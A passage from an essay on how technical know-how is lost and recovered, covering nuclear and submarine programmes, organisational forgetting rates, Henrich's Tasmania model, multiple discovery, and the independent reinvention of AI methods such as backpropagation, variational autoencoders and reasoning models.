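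The £1.35 billion overrun, 53 percent of the original contract price, had several causes besides the gap. The contract paid the yard for lengths of installed pipe and cable, so workers fitted them before the design was complete and later had to rip them out. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years, and inflation was higher than the contract had allowed for. RAND does not divide the overrun among the causes, so the total does not show what the gap alone cost. RAND's view is that the mistake was to set a price and a schedule without allowing for the need to rebuild the skill. It does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap, since keeping designers busy between programmes would also have cost money.

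### Preserving knowledge at Los Alamos

The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) similarly concludes from submarine programmes that skills in design, construction and management fade unless organisations record past lessons and use them. It adds that organisations also need to record the circumstances of each lesson, because a lesson from one programme may not apply to another. Los Alamos has worried about losing expertise for years. Fialka, in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, wrote that one retiring designer was credited with 42 warheads at a time when China had built and tested 45 in all.

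A magazine issue from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes the laboratory's current efforts, which start with its archive. The National Security Research Center, which the laboratory set up in 2019, holds tens of millions of items and is digitising them. A new search tool called Terrier uses AI to index the documents, which staff calculated would take a person about 2,000 years. Users ask questions in a chat window, and Terrier returns passages from more than two million classified documents. To build its first index, the team interviewed weapons experts about the main concepts in their field and how they relate.

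A search tool can find only what somebody recorded, so it would not have found the Fogbank impurity in the old files. Los Alamos therefore also relies on people learning from one another. At an accelerator that takes X-ray images of imploding mock warhead parts, a physicist with 54 years at the laboratory started a scheme in which recent graduates begin by working beside the machine's operators. The scheme took three recruits in its first year and four in its second.

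### Why recovery was possible

In all three cases a rich government wanted the capability back and could tolerate delays and pay for overruns. The pit makers also had detailed records, the Fogbank team had a working pilot plant, and Barrow could get help from Electric Boat. None of these programmes had to start with only the knowledge that the thing was possible, so none was a case of uninvention. Their costs are a poor guide to what would happen if every experienced team in the world had disbanded.

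Managers in two of the cases learned how much skill they had lost only after they had committed to a schedule. An organisation gets few signs that a skill is fading while it isn't using it. The faults in Fogbank emerged six months before the first warhead was due, and those in the Astute programme five years after the contract. An earlier NNSA review had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

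Old stock can sometimes substitute for know-how. While refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, NNSA needed a plastic it no longer made. It tried and failed to develop an alternative, then salvaged the original material from bombs it was dismantling. This solved the immediate problem without anyone relearning how to make the plastic, but it worked only because the military had reduced the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

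These cases are also a biased sample, because auditors documented them after somebody wanted the product enough to pay to bring it back. When a technology loses its customers as well as its makers, nobody tries to rebuild it, so the cost of rebuilding it remains unknown.

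## How fast organisations and populations lose skills

The engineers who restarted Fogbank production learned how much skill they had lost only when they needed it again. Economists can estimate such losses as they happen if a factory keeps working at an uneven pace and records the labour hours for each product.

### Measuring forgetting from production records

The method starts from the learning curve. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that whenever the total number of aircraft a factory had built doubled, the labour needed for the next one fell by about 20 percent. Economists write this as

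L = A × K^θ

where L is the labour that one unit takes, A is a constant that sets the scale, K is the factory's accumulated know-how, and θ is a negative number that describes how strongly know-how reduces labour. Doubling K multiplies L by 2^θ, so Wright's 20 percent corresponds to a θ of about −0.32.

In Wright's version K is just total past output. An aircraft finished ten years ago counts for as much as one finished last month, so the factory can never forget anything. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed for forgetting by treating know-how as a stock that leaks:

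K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here t counts months, q is new output, and λ is the retention rate. If λ is 1, none of the stock is lost and the equation reduces to Wright's. If λ is 0.9, a tenth of the stock is lost each month and only new production can replace it. When production stops, q is zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion each month, so it halves in ln 0.5 / ln λ months.

Researchers cannot observe K directly, so they look for the values of λ and θ that best reproduce the recorded labour hours. This requires output that rises and falls. At a steady rate of production, the stock settles at q/(1−λ), where new experience replaces what is lost. Labour hours then level off, much as they would in a factory that never forgot but had little left to learn. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) gives the example of records that might fit either a 20 percent learning rate with no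 forgetting or a 25 percent rate with 5 percent forgetting. A slump in orders helps to distinguish the two, because a factory gets worse at its work only if it forgets.

### The Liberty ships

American shipyards in the Second World War left an unusually good set of records because many yards built the same vessel. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) reports that 16 yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, in four years. The first ships took more than six months to build, but by late 1943 the yards needed about thirty days per ship.

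Argote and colleagues concluded from these records that know-how gained through production depreciates rapidly, and that a yard's total past output greatly overstates how much it retains. They also found that yards which opened later started out more productive, but yards already operating gained nothing detectable from what other yards were learning. César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, gives their estimate of the loss as 15 to 25 percent a month in a passage quoted by the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. The upper figure means a λ of 0.75 and a half-life of about 2.4 months. At that rate, a yard that closed for a year would keep about 3 percent of its know-how.

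Later work has not supported such a fast rate. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6 percent a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, which is right only at 6 percent. At 3 percent, it would take nearly two years.

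One likely reason for the difference is that the yards built more than one type of ship. When a yard switches to an unfamiliar type, its labour hours rise for a while even if nobody has forgotten anything. An analysis that treats all output as alike can explain the rise only by lowering λ. The archive records were detailed enough for Thompson to control for changes in the product mix.

The yards may also have had less skill to forget than their output suggested. In the published version of the earlier study, Thompson (2001) added data on investment in equipment and found that the estimated learning rate depended on whether these data were included. Equipment can keep raising output after workers leave. Part of the apparent productivity gain also reflected a decline in the ships' quality, and a yard that saves hours by welding less carefully has not gained know-how.

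### The Lockheed L-1011

The best evidence for forgetting comes from Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, in a chaotic market where it competed with a very similar plane, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year. Benkard obtained Lockheed's records of the direct labour used on each plane, which are complete for all but the last twelve.

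Over the first 112 planes, the hours needed to build each one fell along a classic learning curve. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Learning alone cannot explain why the hours then climbed to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

Benkard tested several other explanations. Machinists went on strike in late 1977, but output was already very low and the settlement changed little in their contract. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on its payroll through the slump, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked as output recovered. Adding forgetting to the model improved the fit far more than any of the other explanations did, and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation that the ordinary learning curve had left unexplained. Benkard estimated λ at 0.952 a month.

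Part of the rise in hours came from a new model rather than from forgetting. In 1978 Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other, although the same plants built both. The first -500 therefore took about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the old type would have. Once he allowed for this, λ rose to 0.960, which gives a half-life of about 17 months and leaves 61 percent of the stock of experience after a year without production. Ignoring the change of product had made forgetting look faster than it was, and probably did the same for the Liberty ships.

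With Benkard's θ of −0.63, a one-year stop that loses 39 percent of the stock would raise the labour needed for the next plane by about 36 percent. That would hurt a manufacturer already losing money on every sale, but the factory could still make the plane. With a λ of 0.75 and the same θ, the labour would rise almost ninefold, so the disputed retention rate determines whether a year's pause is an added expense or close to a fresh start.

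### How much of the loss is turnover

Lockheed's know-how was mostly in its workforce. When orders fell, the company laid people off, and when orders recovered, it often could not rehire them. Its contract with the machinists' union made the disruption worse. The contract required Lockheed to fill vacancies from within where it could, even if that meant retraining someone, and it let senior workers who faced a layoff take the jobs of junior ones. A single opening could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them. Benkard could not tell how much of the forgetting came from these moves and how much from individuals losing their skills.

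*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011) separated these effects by studying ambulance companies in Mississippi, whose records identify the paramedic on every call. David and Brachet measured how long crews took to get injured people to hospital, and used about 613,000 calls over 15 years to reconstruct each paramedic's experience. A company kept about 70 percent of its experience from one quarter to the next, so about a quarter of it lasted a year.

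From one quarter to the next, companies kept 77 percent of the experience of paramedics who stayed and 37 percent of the experience of those who had left. If a newcomer with no experience replaces an average paramedic, turnover accounts for about 62 percent of the company's forgetting. Earlier researchers tried to account for turnover by adding hiring and departure rates to their equations. David and Brachet show that this works poorly because losing a veteran changes the departure rate by the same amount as losing a recent recruit.

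The estimates so far compare as follows. The ambulance figure is a conversion from quarters to months.

| Study | Industry | Monthly retention rate | Half-life | Left after a year without practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, as Hidalgo reports them | Liberty ships | 0.75 to 0.85 | 2.4 to 4.3 months | 3 to 14% |
| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports the study | Liberty ships | 0.94 to 0.97, possibly 1 | 11 to 23 months, or no loss | 48 to 69%, or all |
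| Benkard | L-1011 airliners | 0.96 | 17 months | 61% |
| David and Brachet | Ambulance services | 0.89 | 6 months | 24% |

These industries are unusual. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented forgetting only in shipbuilding, aircraft production and service franchises, which he notes all depend heavily on labour and have high turnover. He thought forgetting was unlikely to matter in every industry.

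Individuals also forget some skills faster than others. The laboratory study *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* reports earlier psychological findings that people forget little of a task that needs continuous control, such as riding a bicycle, but a good deal of a task made up of a sequence of steps, such as operating a computer. This makes the loss of tacit knowledge somewhat less worrying, because cyclists keep for decades a skill they cannot put into words, and the steps people forget are fairly easy to write down. A long pause within one career should therefore do less harm to tacit skill than the retirement of everyone who has it.

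Uninvention also depends on where workers go when they leave. A mechanic whom Lockheed laid off in 1975 still knew how to rivet a fuselage and might have taken that skill to another manufacturer. Retention rates for single firms therefore overstate how fast a whole society loses skills, because some of the know-how a firm loses remains in the country.

### Loss across generations

An isolated society cannot hire experts from elsewhere, so each generation has to learn from the one before. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that a small population may do this too badly to keep its harder skills. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, with one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeologists have found that earlier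 Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but stopped doing both a little over 3,000 years ago.

Henrich imagines a population of N people in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, whose skill is h. Most copies fall short, and the most common result is h − α, where α measures how hard the skill is to learn. Results vary around that value because learners make different mistakes and guesses, and β measures how widely they vary. Henrich draws the results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a learner occasionally surpasses the person they copied.

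Two properties of this curve give the result. Its average lies βγ above its most common value, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The best of N draws lies, on average, a further β ln N above the average. The new generation's average skill is therefore h − α + βγ. The old generation's best member, in turn, was about β ln N above the old average, so h equals that old average plus β ln N. Subtracting the old average from the new one leaves

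change in average skill = −α + β(γ + ln N)

The first term is what a typical learner loses in copying. The second is what the population gains from its luckiest or most inventive learner, whom everyone in the next generation will copy. A larger population has more chances to produce such a person. Skill stays level when the two terms cancel, which happens at a population of

N* = e^(α/β − γ)

Skill declines in populations smaller than N* and grows in larger ones. If α is five times β, N* is about 80 people. At seven times it is about 620, and at nine times about 4,550, which is more than the population of Tasmania. An isolated group could therefore keep its simple skills and lose the difficult ones. But a modest fall in population makes little difference, because the change in skill per generation depends on the logarithm of N. Halving the population lowers that change by only 0.69β.

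Henrich did not measure α or β for any Tasmanian craft, so he shows how a population of 4,000 could lose a skill but doesn't establish that the Tasmanians lost one this way. His critics doubt that they did. Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the islanders' technology was adequate for the way they lived. In his comparison of hunter-gatherer peoples, toolkits were more elaborate where the environment made getting food riskier, and population size did not explain the differences. If Tasmanians stopped fishing because they could get more from other food for the same effort, they abandoned the skill before they forgot it, and a larger population might have done the same.

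Krist Vaesen and colleagues, in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), also challenged the assumption that everyone copies the best. They pointed out that in many small societies children learn crafts mainly from their parents. If each learner copies one parent, average skill changes by −α + βγ, and population size, N, drops out of the equation. They also judged that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence for an effect of population size was weak. In *On the Nature of Cultural Transmission Networks* (2011), however, Henrich and James Broesch report that Fijian villagers favoured people they thought knowledgeable when asked whom they would go to for advice on fishing, yams and medicinal plants. Learners probably do some of each, beginning at home and later seeking out experts, which would leave population size with a weaker effect than Henrich's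 equation gives it.

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size in *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013). They showed volunteers how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game, then had them play in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills. The result supports Henrich's mechanism under the conditions he assumed, because players could compare scores to find the best person to copy. It cannot show whether Tasmanians learned that way, and a game played in one sitting is weak evidence about changes over thousands of years.

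### What the equations leave out

Both equations assume that know-how exists only in people who practise it or have just watched someone else practise it, and neither has a term for written records. In Henrich's model, if no learner matches the best toolmaker of one generation, that person's extra skill is lost, and the next generation has only a less skilled toolmaker to copy. A written description or a well-preserved tool would let later learners aim at the old standard, but it might not be enough to reach it, as the impurity missing from the Fogbank records showed.

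Retention rates estimated from riveters or paramedics also leave out machines that do skilled work, such as those that took over PCR, and the weights and code that remain when an AI company's staff leave. They would therefore exaggerate how much the company's ability to run existing models declines.

The third omission is deliberate relearning. In the stock equation, a factory can gain know-how only by producing, so the equation cannot represent a training course, a research programme or a hundred American engineers arriving to rescue a submarine project. In Henrich's model, improvements come from lucky variations in copying, and nobody tries to recover a lost technique. Yet archaeologists taught themselves to work flint with no living toolmaker to copy.

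The stock equation is especially unreliable over long gaps. With λ at 0.96, a factory that stopped for 15 years, as Fogbank production did, would keep less than a tenth of one percent of its know-how. Lockheed's production never stopped for nearly that long, so Benkard's estimate cannot show whether the monthly rate of loss stays constant. The loss may well slow once the people most likely to leave have gone and the easily forgotten steps have been forgotten. Even if almost no know-how remained in the workforce, the equation would not give the recovery cost, which also depends on the surviving records and equipment and on the effort put into relearning the work.

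## Independent reinvention of ideas

A lost idea can also come back even if no records or practitioners survive, because somebody else may think of it. Bostrom assumes this when he says that physicists would rediscover a forgotten weapon once they resumed research. The evidence is multiple discovery, in which separate people or teams find the same idea independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection.

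### Why sociologists thought discoveries inevitable

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. In one example, quoted in Kelly's *Convergence* (2010), at least six men claimed to have independently put electric power on the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable, "given the railroad and electric motors".

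In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton hypothesized that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", as quoted in University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He included singletons, which only one person seems to have made. Brooke explains in the *London Review of Books* that Merton thought singletons were multiples cut short. Once a discovery is public, anyone else close to making it stops, so no second discoverer appears in the record. Merton's evidence was how much scientists worry about who will be first.

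One of Merton's cases comes close to showing what happens when an idea is lost. Many discoveries by Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher, remained unknown after his death, so the other scientists who made them again could not have been copying him. But those scientists worked in a flourishing scientific community, which a society that had stopped doing research would not have.

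In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton warned that if fewer and fewer scientists worked on a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

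### Objections to the lists

Lists of independent reinventions may count inventions as the same when they are only similar. This dispute is sharpest in patent law, which rewards inventors on the theory that others would not have produced what they did. Mark Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) argues against this theory, using surveys of hundreds of important technologies to show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) replies that he wrongly assumed the teams had invented the same thing. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) disputes his factual claims about inventors including Thomas Edison, James Watt and the Wright brothers.

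In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley (2011) described inventors as "building on and racing against each other". This description is reasonable, but it weakens the case for independence, since people who build on one another's work are not starting from nothing. The same difficulty arises with scientific papers. Michaël Bikard, who looks for "paper twins" that report the same discovery, writes in INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more alike than others.

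These differences matter less for recovering a technology than for awarding a patent. A society that had lost Edison's light bulb could have lit its houses with Joseph Swan's, even if a court would have found the two bulbs distinct. A substitute only has to be good enough, although many earlier light bulbs were not, because they worked but were impractical.

The lists also leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they cannot show how common multiple discoveries are. Lemley says that these single discoveries often come from an accident or an experimental error rather than a deliberate search. Nobody could count on such an accident happening again, so these ideas might be among the hardest to recover.

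### How often people find the same thing

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that start from all the ideas in a field, not just the famous cases. One used a database to which structural biologists submit almost every protein structure they work out, usually in confidence before publication. The database therefore shows when two teams worked on closely related proteins without seeing each other's results, which happened for 2.9 percent of proteins. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implies a similar chance of duplication for any given project, about 2.5 percent.

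Clancy estimates from these rates that if a scientist dropped an idea, the chance that nobody else would publish it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent, assuming a 2 to 3 percent chance of publication each year. American patent disputes suggest that simultaneous invention is even rarer, by a wide margin. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided only 1,329 cases in which two parties claimed to have invented the same thing first, about 0.02 percent of the applications it granted over a comparable period.

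Important ideas are much more likely to be reinvented independently. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter searched for other people who had worked on each of about 190 historic inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found plausibly independent efforts for 105 of them. For 72, more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. The proportions varied little between chemical, mechanical and electrical inventions, and he saw no clear change over time.

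Potter excluded obvious copying, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock apparently developed only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Potter also counted designs that nobody had built, provided they could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs tried to patent its own, though he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of his day.

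Potter and Clancy differ mainly because they sampled different things. More people work on a problem when they can see that solving it would be valuable, and the protein studies confirm this. Clancy calculates that an idea with a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year has only a 12 percent chance of staying undiscovered for 20 years. He therefore expects the central ideas of science to be robust and the peripheral ones to be fragile. He worries most about ideas whose importance nobody can foresee. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and its rate of multiples was still high. But Potter did not separate these ideas from the rest, and he calls his evidence weak.

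### The arithmetic of rediscovery

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed in the late 1970s that chance could explain both why several people independently make the same discovery and why some discoveries are missed. Suppose 300 researchers work in a field and each has a 1 percent chance of making a certain discovery within ten years, whatever the others do. The expected number of independent discoveries is 300 × 0.01 = 3. The chance that all 300 fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

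When many people each have a small chance of success, the number of discoveries follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k discoveries is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

and the chance of none is e^(−μ). If a ban or a disaster leaves only 30 of the 300 researchers, μ falls from 3 to 0.3.

| Independent discoveries in ten years | 300 researchers (μ = 3) | 30 researchers (μ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
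| None | 5% | 74% |
| One | 15% | 22% |
| Two or more | 80% | 4% |

The larger field would probably produce a multiple, and a sociologist might well call the discovery inevitable. In the smaller field, it is more likely than not that nobody would make the discovery during the decade. The cut delays the discovery but does not prevent it. The average wait grows from a little over three years to about 33, and the chance that nobody has made the discovery after a century is again 5 percent.

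A delay becomes a permanent loss only if the search keeps shrinking. Suppose that μ is 0.3 in the first decade and halves each decade after that, perhaps because researchers retire and few replace them. The expected number of discoveries over all future time is then 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + … = 0.6, so the chance that nobody ever makes the discovery is e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent.

In *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979), Simonton found that historical lists contain many pairs of discoverers, fewer groups of three and very few larger groups. This roughly matches a Poisson distribution in which each possible discovery is made about once on average. At that average, a field would miss about 37 percent of the discoveries within its reach, so many discoveries can be made more than once even when luck plays a large part in what is found.

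The formula also applies to the surveys. Among discoveries that somebody makes, the expected share with more than one discoverer is 1 − μ/(e^μ − 1). The protein figure of 2.9 percent corresponds to a μ of about 0.06, and Potter's 72 inventions out of 190 to a μ of about 0.9. The chance that nobody would have succeeded is then 94 percent for a protein and 41 percent for a historic invention. Both results probably understate the chance of rediscovery, because the counts omit rivals who gave up when they heard the news. The protein result also covers only about the length of one project.

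Real researchers differ in ability and are not independent of one another. Merton described a scientific genius as the equivalent of "a considerable array of other scientists", so losing a few exceptional people could lower μ more than losing the same number of ordinary researchers. The value of μ also changes over time. A 1975 study summarised in Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts* grouped 12,761 scientific contributions from 800 BC to 1900 by period and found that discoveries in chemistry, physics and biology tended to rise and fall together. Whatever slows research in one science may therefore slow it in related sciences too.

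### When scientists are cut off from one another

Wars have separated scientific communities long enough to show whether each side independently makes the other's discoveries. Clancy reports that during the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. The titles of their papers suggest that scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects as the war went on.

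The separation of Soviet and American mathematicians lasted much longer. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had puzzled him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. America had plenty of able mathematicians, but fewer people working in that area.

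North American and Soviet researchers converged on at least one central question. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) includes Cook's theorem, a founding result of theoretical computer science, among simultaneous discoveries. Stephen Cook published it in North America in 1971, and Leonid Levin published an equivalent result in the Soviet Union two years later. This fits Clancy's view that important ideas are more likely to have a second discoverer.

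### Backpropagation

Modern AI depends on backpropagation, which several people discovered independently. To train a neural network, a computer has to work out how much each adjustable number contributed to the error. Backpropagation does this for all the numbers in a single pass, starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. Changing one number at a time and rerunning the network would be far too slow for a large model.

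| Who | When and where | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970, master's thesis, Helsinki | Tracking how rounding errors build up in a computer calculation |
| Paul Werbos | 1974, doctoral thesis, Harvard | Forecasting in the behavioural sciences |
| David Parker | 1982, invention report, Stanford | Training networks |
| Yann LeCun | 1985, conference paper, France | Training networks |
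| David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | 1986, *Nature* | Training networks |

Linnainmaa and Werbos are the clearest case of independence, since they worked on different problems in different countries. Their calculation was the same, and anyone who knew it could have applied it to a neural network, though Linnainmaa did not mention neural networks and a critic could say he made a different discovery. Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group worked closer together in time, when interest in neural networks was reviving, so they shared a problem and much of their reading. In *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986), Rumelhart and colleagues noted that Parker and LeCun had found variants of the method independently.

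Five versions of backpropagation in 16 years is about three a decade, the same as the μ in the worked example. That rate probably overstates how easily people rediscover ideas in AI, because historians searched for backpropagation's precursors only after it became famous, and nobody searches as hard for the precursors of a method that never caught on.

The early versions also had little effect on AI. Both theses were written by 1974, but most people who might have trained networks with the method did not know about them. Merton pointed out that science often loses published discoveries this way until someone makes them again, and that repeated discovery makes an idea more likely to be noticed. Rumelhart's group succeeded where the others had not partly because it showed, in a widely read journal, that networks could learn useful internal features.

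### Variational autoencoders

On 20 December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, released *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. On 16 January 2014, Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind, an AI company in London, released *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Both papers described the network now called a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress data such as images into short codes and can then produce new examples from random codes.

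The difficulty both teams had to overcome was that the network picks each code partly at random, and backpropagation cannot pass through a random choice. Their solution was to draw the randomness separately. The network produces an average m and a spread s, the computer draws a random number ε from a fixed distribution, and the code is

z = m + s × ε

Backpropagation can then adjust m and s as usual, because ε does not depend on the network.

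The papers appeared 27 days apart, too close together for either team to have developed its method after reading the other's. Kingma and Welling later added a note that the DeepMind work was independent of theirs. But both teams knew the same literature and knew that training models of this kind was an open problem. That they found the method at nearly the same time is good evidence that researchers in a busy field will find such an idea more than once, but it is little guide to how long a small or isolated group would take.

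### Reasoning models and the value of a hint

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company had trained the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to imitate. OpenAI said that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning, and it published some examples of the reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the way it calculated rewards.

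On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies published methods for building models similar to OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek for R1 and Moonshot AI for Kimi k1.5. To make an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Neither company needed a program that searches through many possible lines of reasoning or a separate model that grades each step, although many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or the other.

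DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have worked out their recipes independently of each other, but both knew about o1 and discussed it in their reports. This was reinvention with a hint, more like the Soviet bomb after Hiroshima than the work of Linnainmaa and Werbos. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It might well have reached a reasoning model without OpenAI, though nobody can tell how much later.

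The gap of about four months between o1 and the two reports is therefore a poor estimate of how long reinvention takes. DeepSeek had started on parts of the problem before OpenAI announced o1, and it released a preview of its own reasoning model only ten weeks after the announcement. DeepSeek may also have had more direct help. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers written by those models.

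Knowing that a result is possible helps AI researchers, as it helped bomb designers after 1945. It raises μ because more people try and each attempt is more likely to succeed. Managers fund work they know can succeed, and researchers drop approaches that the announcement makes less plausible. The hint is often more specific in AI than it was for the bomb, because developers usually publish test scores that show how good the result can get, and anyone with access to the model can study its answers.

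If all reasoning models and the papers about them disappeared, millions of people would still remember that computers had solved hard mathematics problems by reasoning at length, so researchers would know what to aim for. But they would still need a capable language model to start from, because training a model by rewarding correct answers only works if it sometimes produces them.

### The decline and return of neural networks

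The long decline in neural network research might have shown whether a field's ideas can be forgotten. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify patterns. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn certain tasks. They also judged, without proof, that adding layers would not help much. Most researchers and funders turned to programs that manipulate symbols according to rules.

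Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He rejects the usual story that a mathematical proof ended neural network research. Researchers already knew about the limits of a single layer, and some groups, unable to find a good way to train several layers, had moved to other work before *Perceptrons* came out. In his account, the book mattered because people came to read it as showing that the whole approach had failed, at a time when supporters of symbolic AI were competing for the same money and recruits.

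Olazaran also shows that neural network research never stopped entirely. Researchers such as Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan carried on through the 1970s. Even in this smaller field, Kohonen and the American James Anderson independently published very similar models of how a network could store memories in 1972.

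When interest in neural networks returned in the 1980s, researchers could still read Rosenblatt and talk to people who had worked on networks throughout. Backpropagation for networks with several layers made the revival possible, and the perceptron builders never had that method. So although the field had been partly abandoned, researchers did not have to recover a lost skill.

The 17 years from *Perceptrons* to the *Nature* paper were also a short test of forgetting. They spanned less than one career, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi thought uninvention might need two generations without practice. The episode is better evidence of delay. Werbos had a usable method by 1974, and a larger community might have adopted it sooner. But computers also became much faster during those years, so the loss of researchers doesn't explain the whole delay.

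### Whether anyone could have replaced the transformer

Almost every leading language model since 2018 has used the transformer. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. Earlier language models usually read a text one word at a time. During training, a transformer processes all the words in a text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. It uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each word should draw on the others.

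The transformer's ingredients were already widely available. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a way to use attention in machine translation in 2014. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, a Facebook team led by Jonas Gehring released a translation system that also processed words in parallel and used attention, but it relied on a convolutional network. The transformer itself has no well-documented second inventor. It could be one of Merton's forestalled multiples, since nobody had a reason to reinvent it once Google had published it, but no evidence could refute that explanation.

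Later work gives a better idea of whether AI needed the transformer. Albert Gu and Tri Dao reported in *Mamba* (2023) that a model without attention matched transformers twice its size on language tasks. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, compared larger models, each with 8 billion adjustable numbers, trained on the same data. The Mamba model did as well as the transformer on many tasks but worse when it had to copy details exactly from a text or learn from examples in the prompt. A hybrid that used attention in only 7 percent of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 of the study's standard tests.

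These are not independent reinventions, because the designers knew what transformers could do, measured their own models against them and borrowed training methods developed for them. Their success shows that other designs can do much of the same work, but not how soon anyone would have found those designs without the transformer. The hybrid also suggests that some attention is useful, and attention was introduced in 2014, three years before the transformer.

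Work on images provides a cleaner comparison, because convolutional networks are decades older than transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks to recognise images with as much computing power as others had used for transformers, and got similar results. The convolutional networks did benefit from training techniques developed since they were invented. But without transformers, researchers would still have had convolutional networks to build on, and spending more on chips could have made up for much of what transformers offered, at least for images.

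## Rebuilding AI from published methods, code and data

A team needs more than a good idea, such as the transformer, to build a model. Suppose everyone who had ever trained a frontier model were gone, but the papers, public code and public data survived. A team of able programmers with plenty of chips would have to work from the documents, as Soviet physicists did with Fuchs's description of the bomb. Their progress would depend on how much the documents left out and how hard it would be to work out the rest.

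### What a paper leaves out

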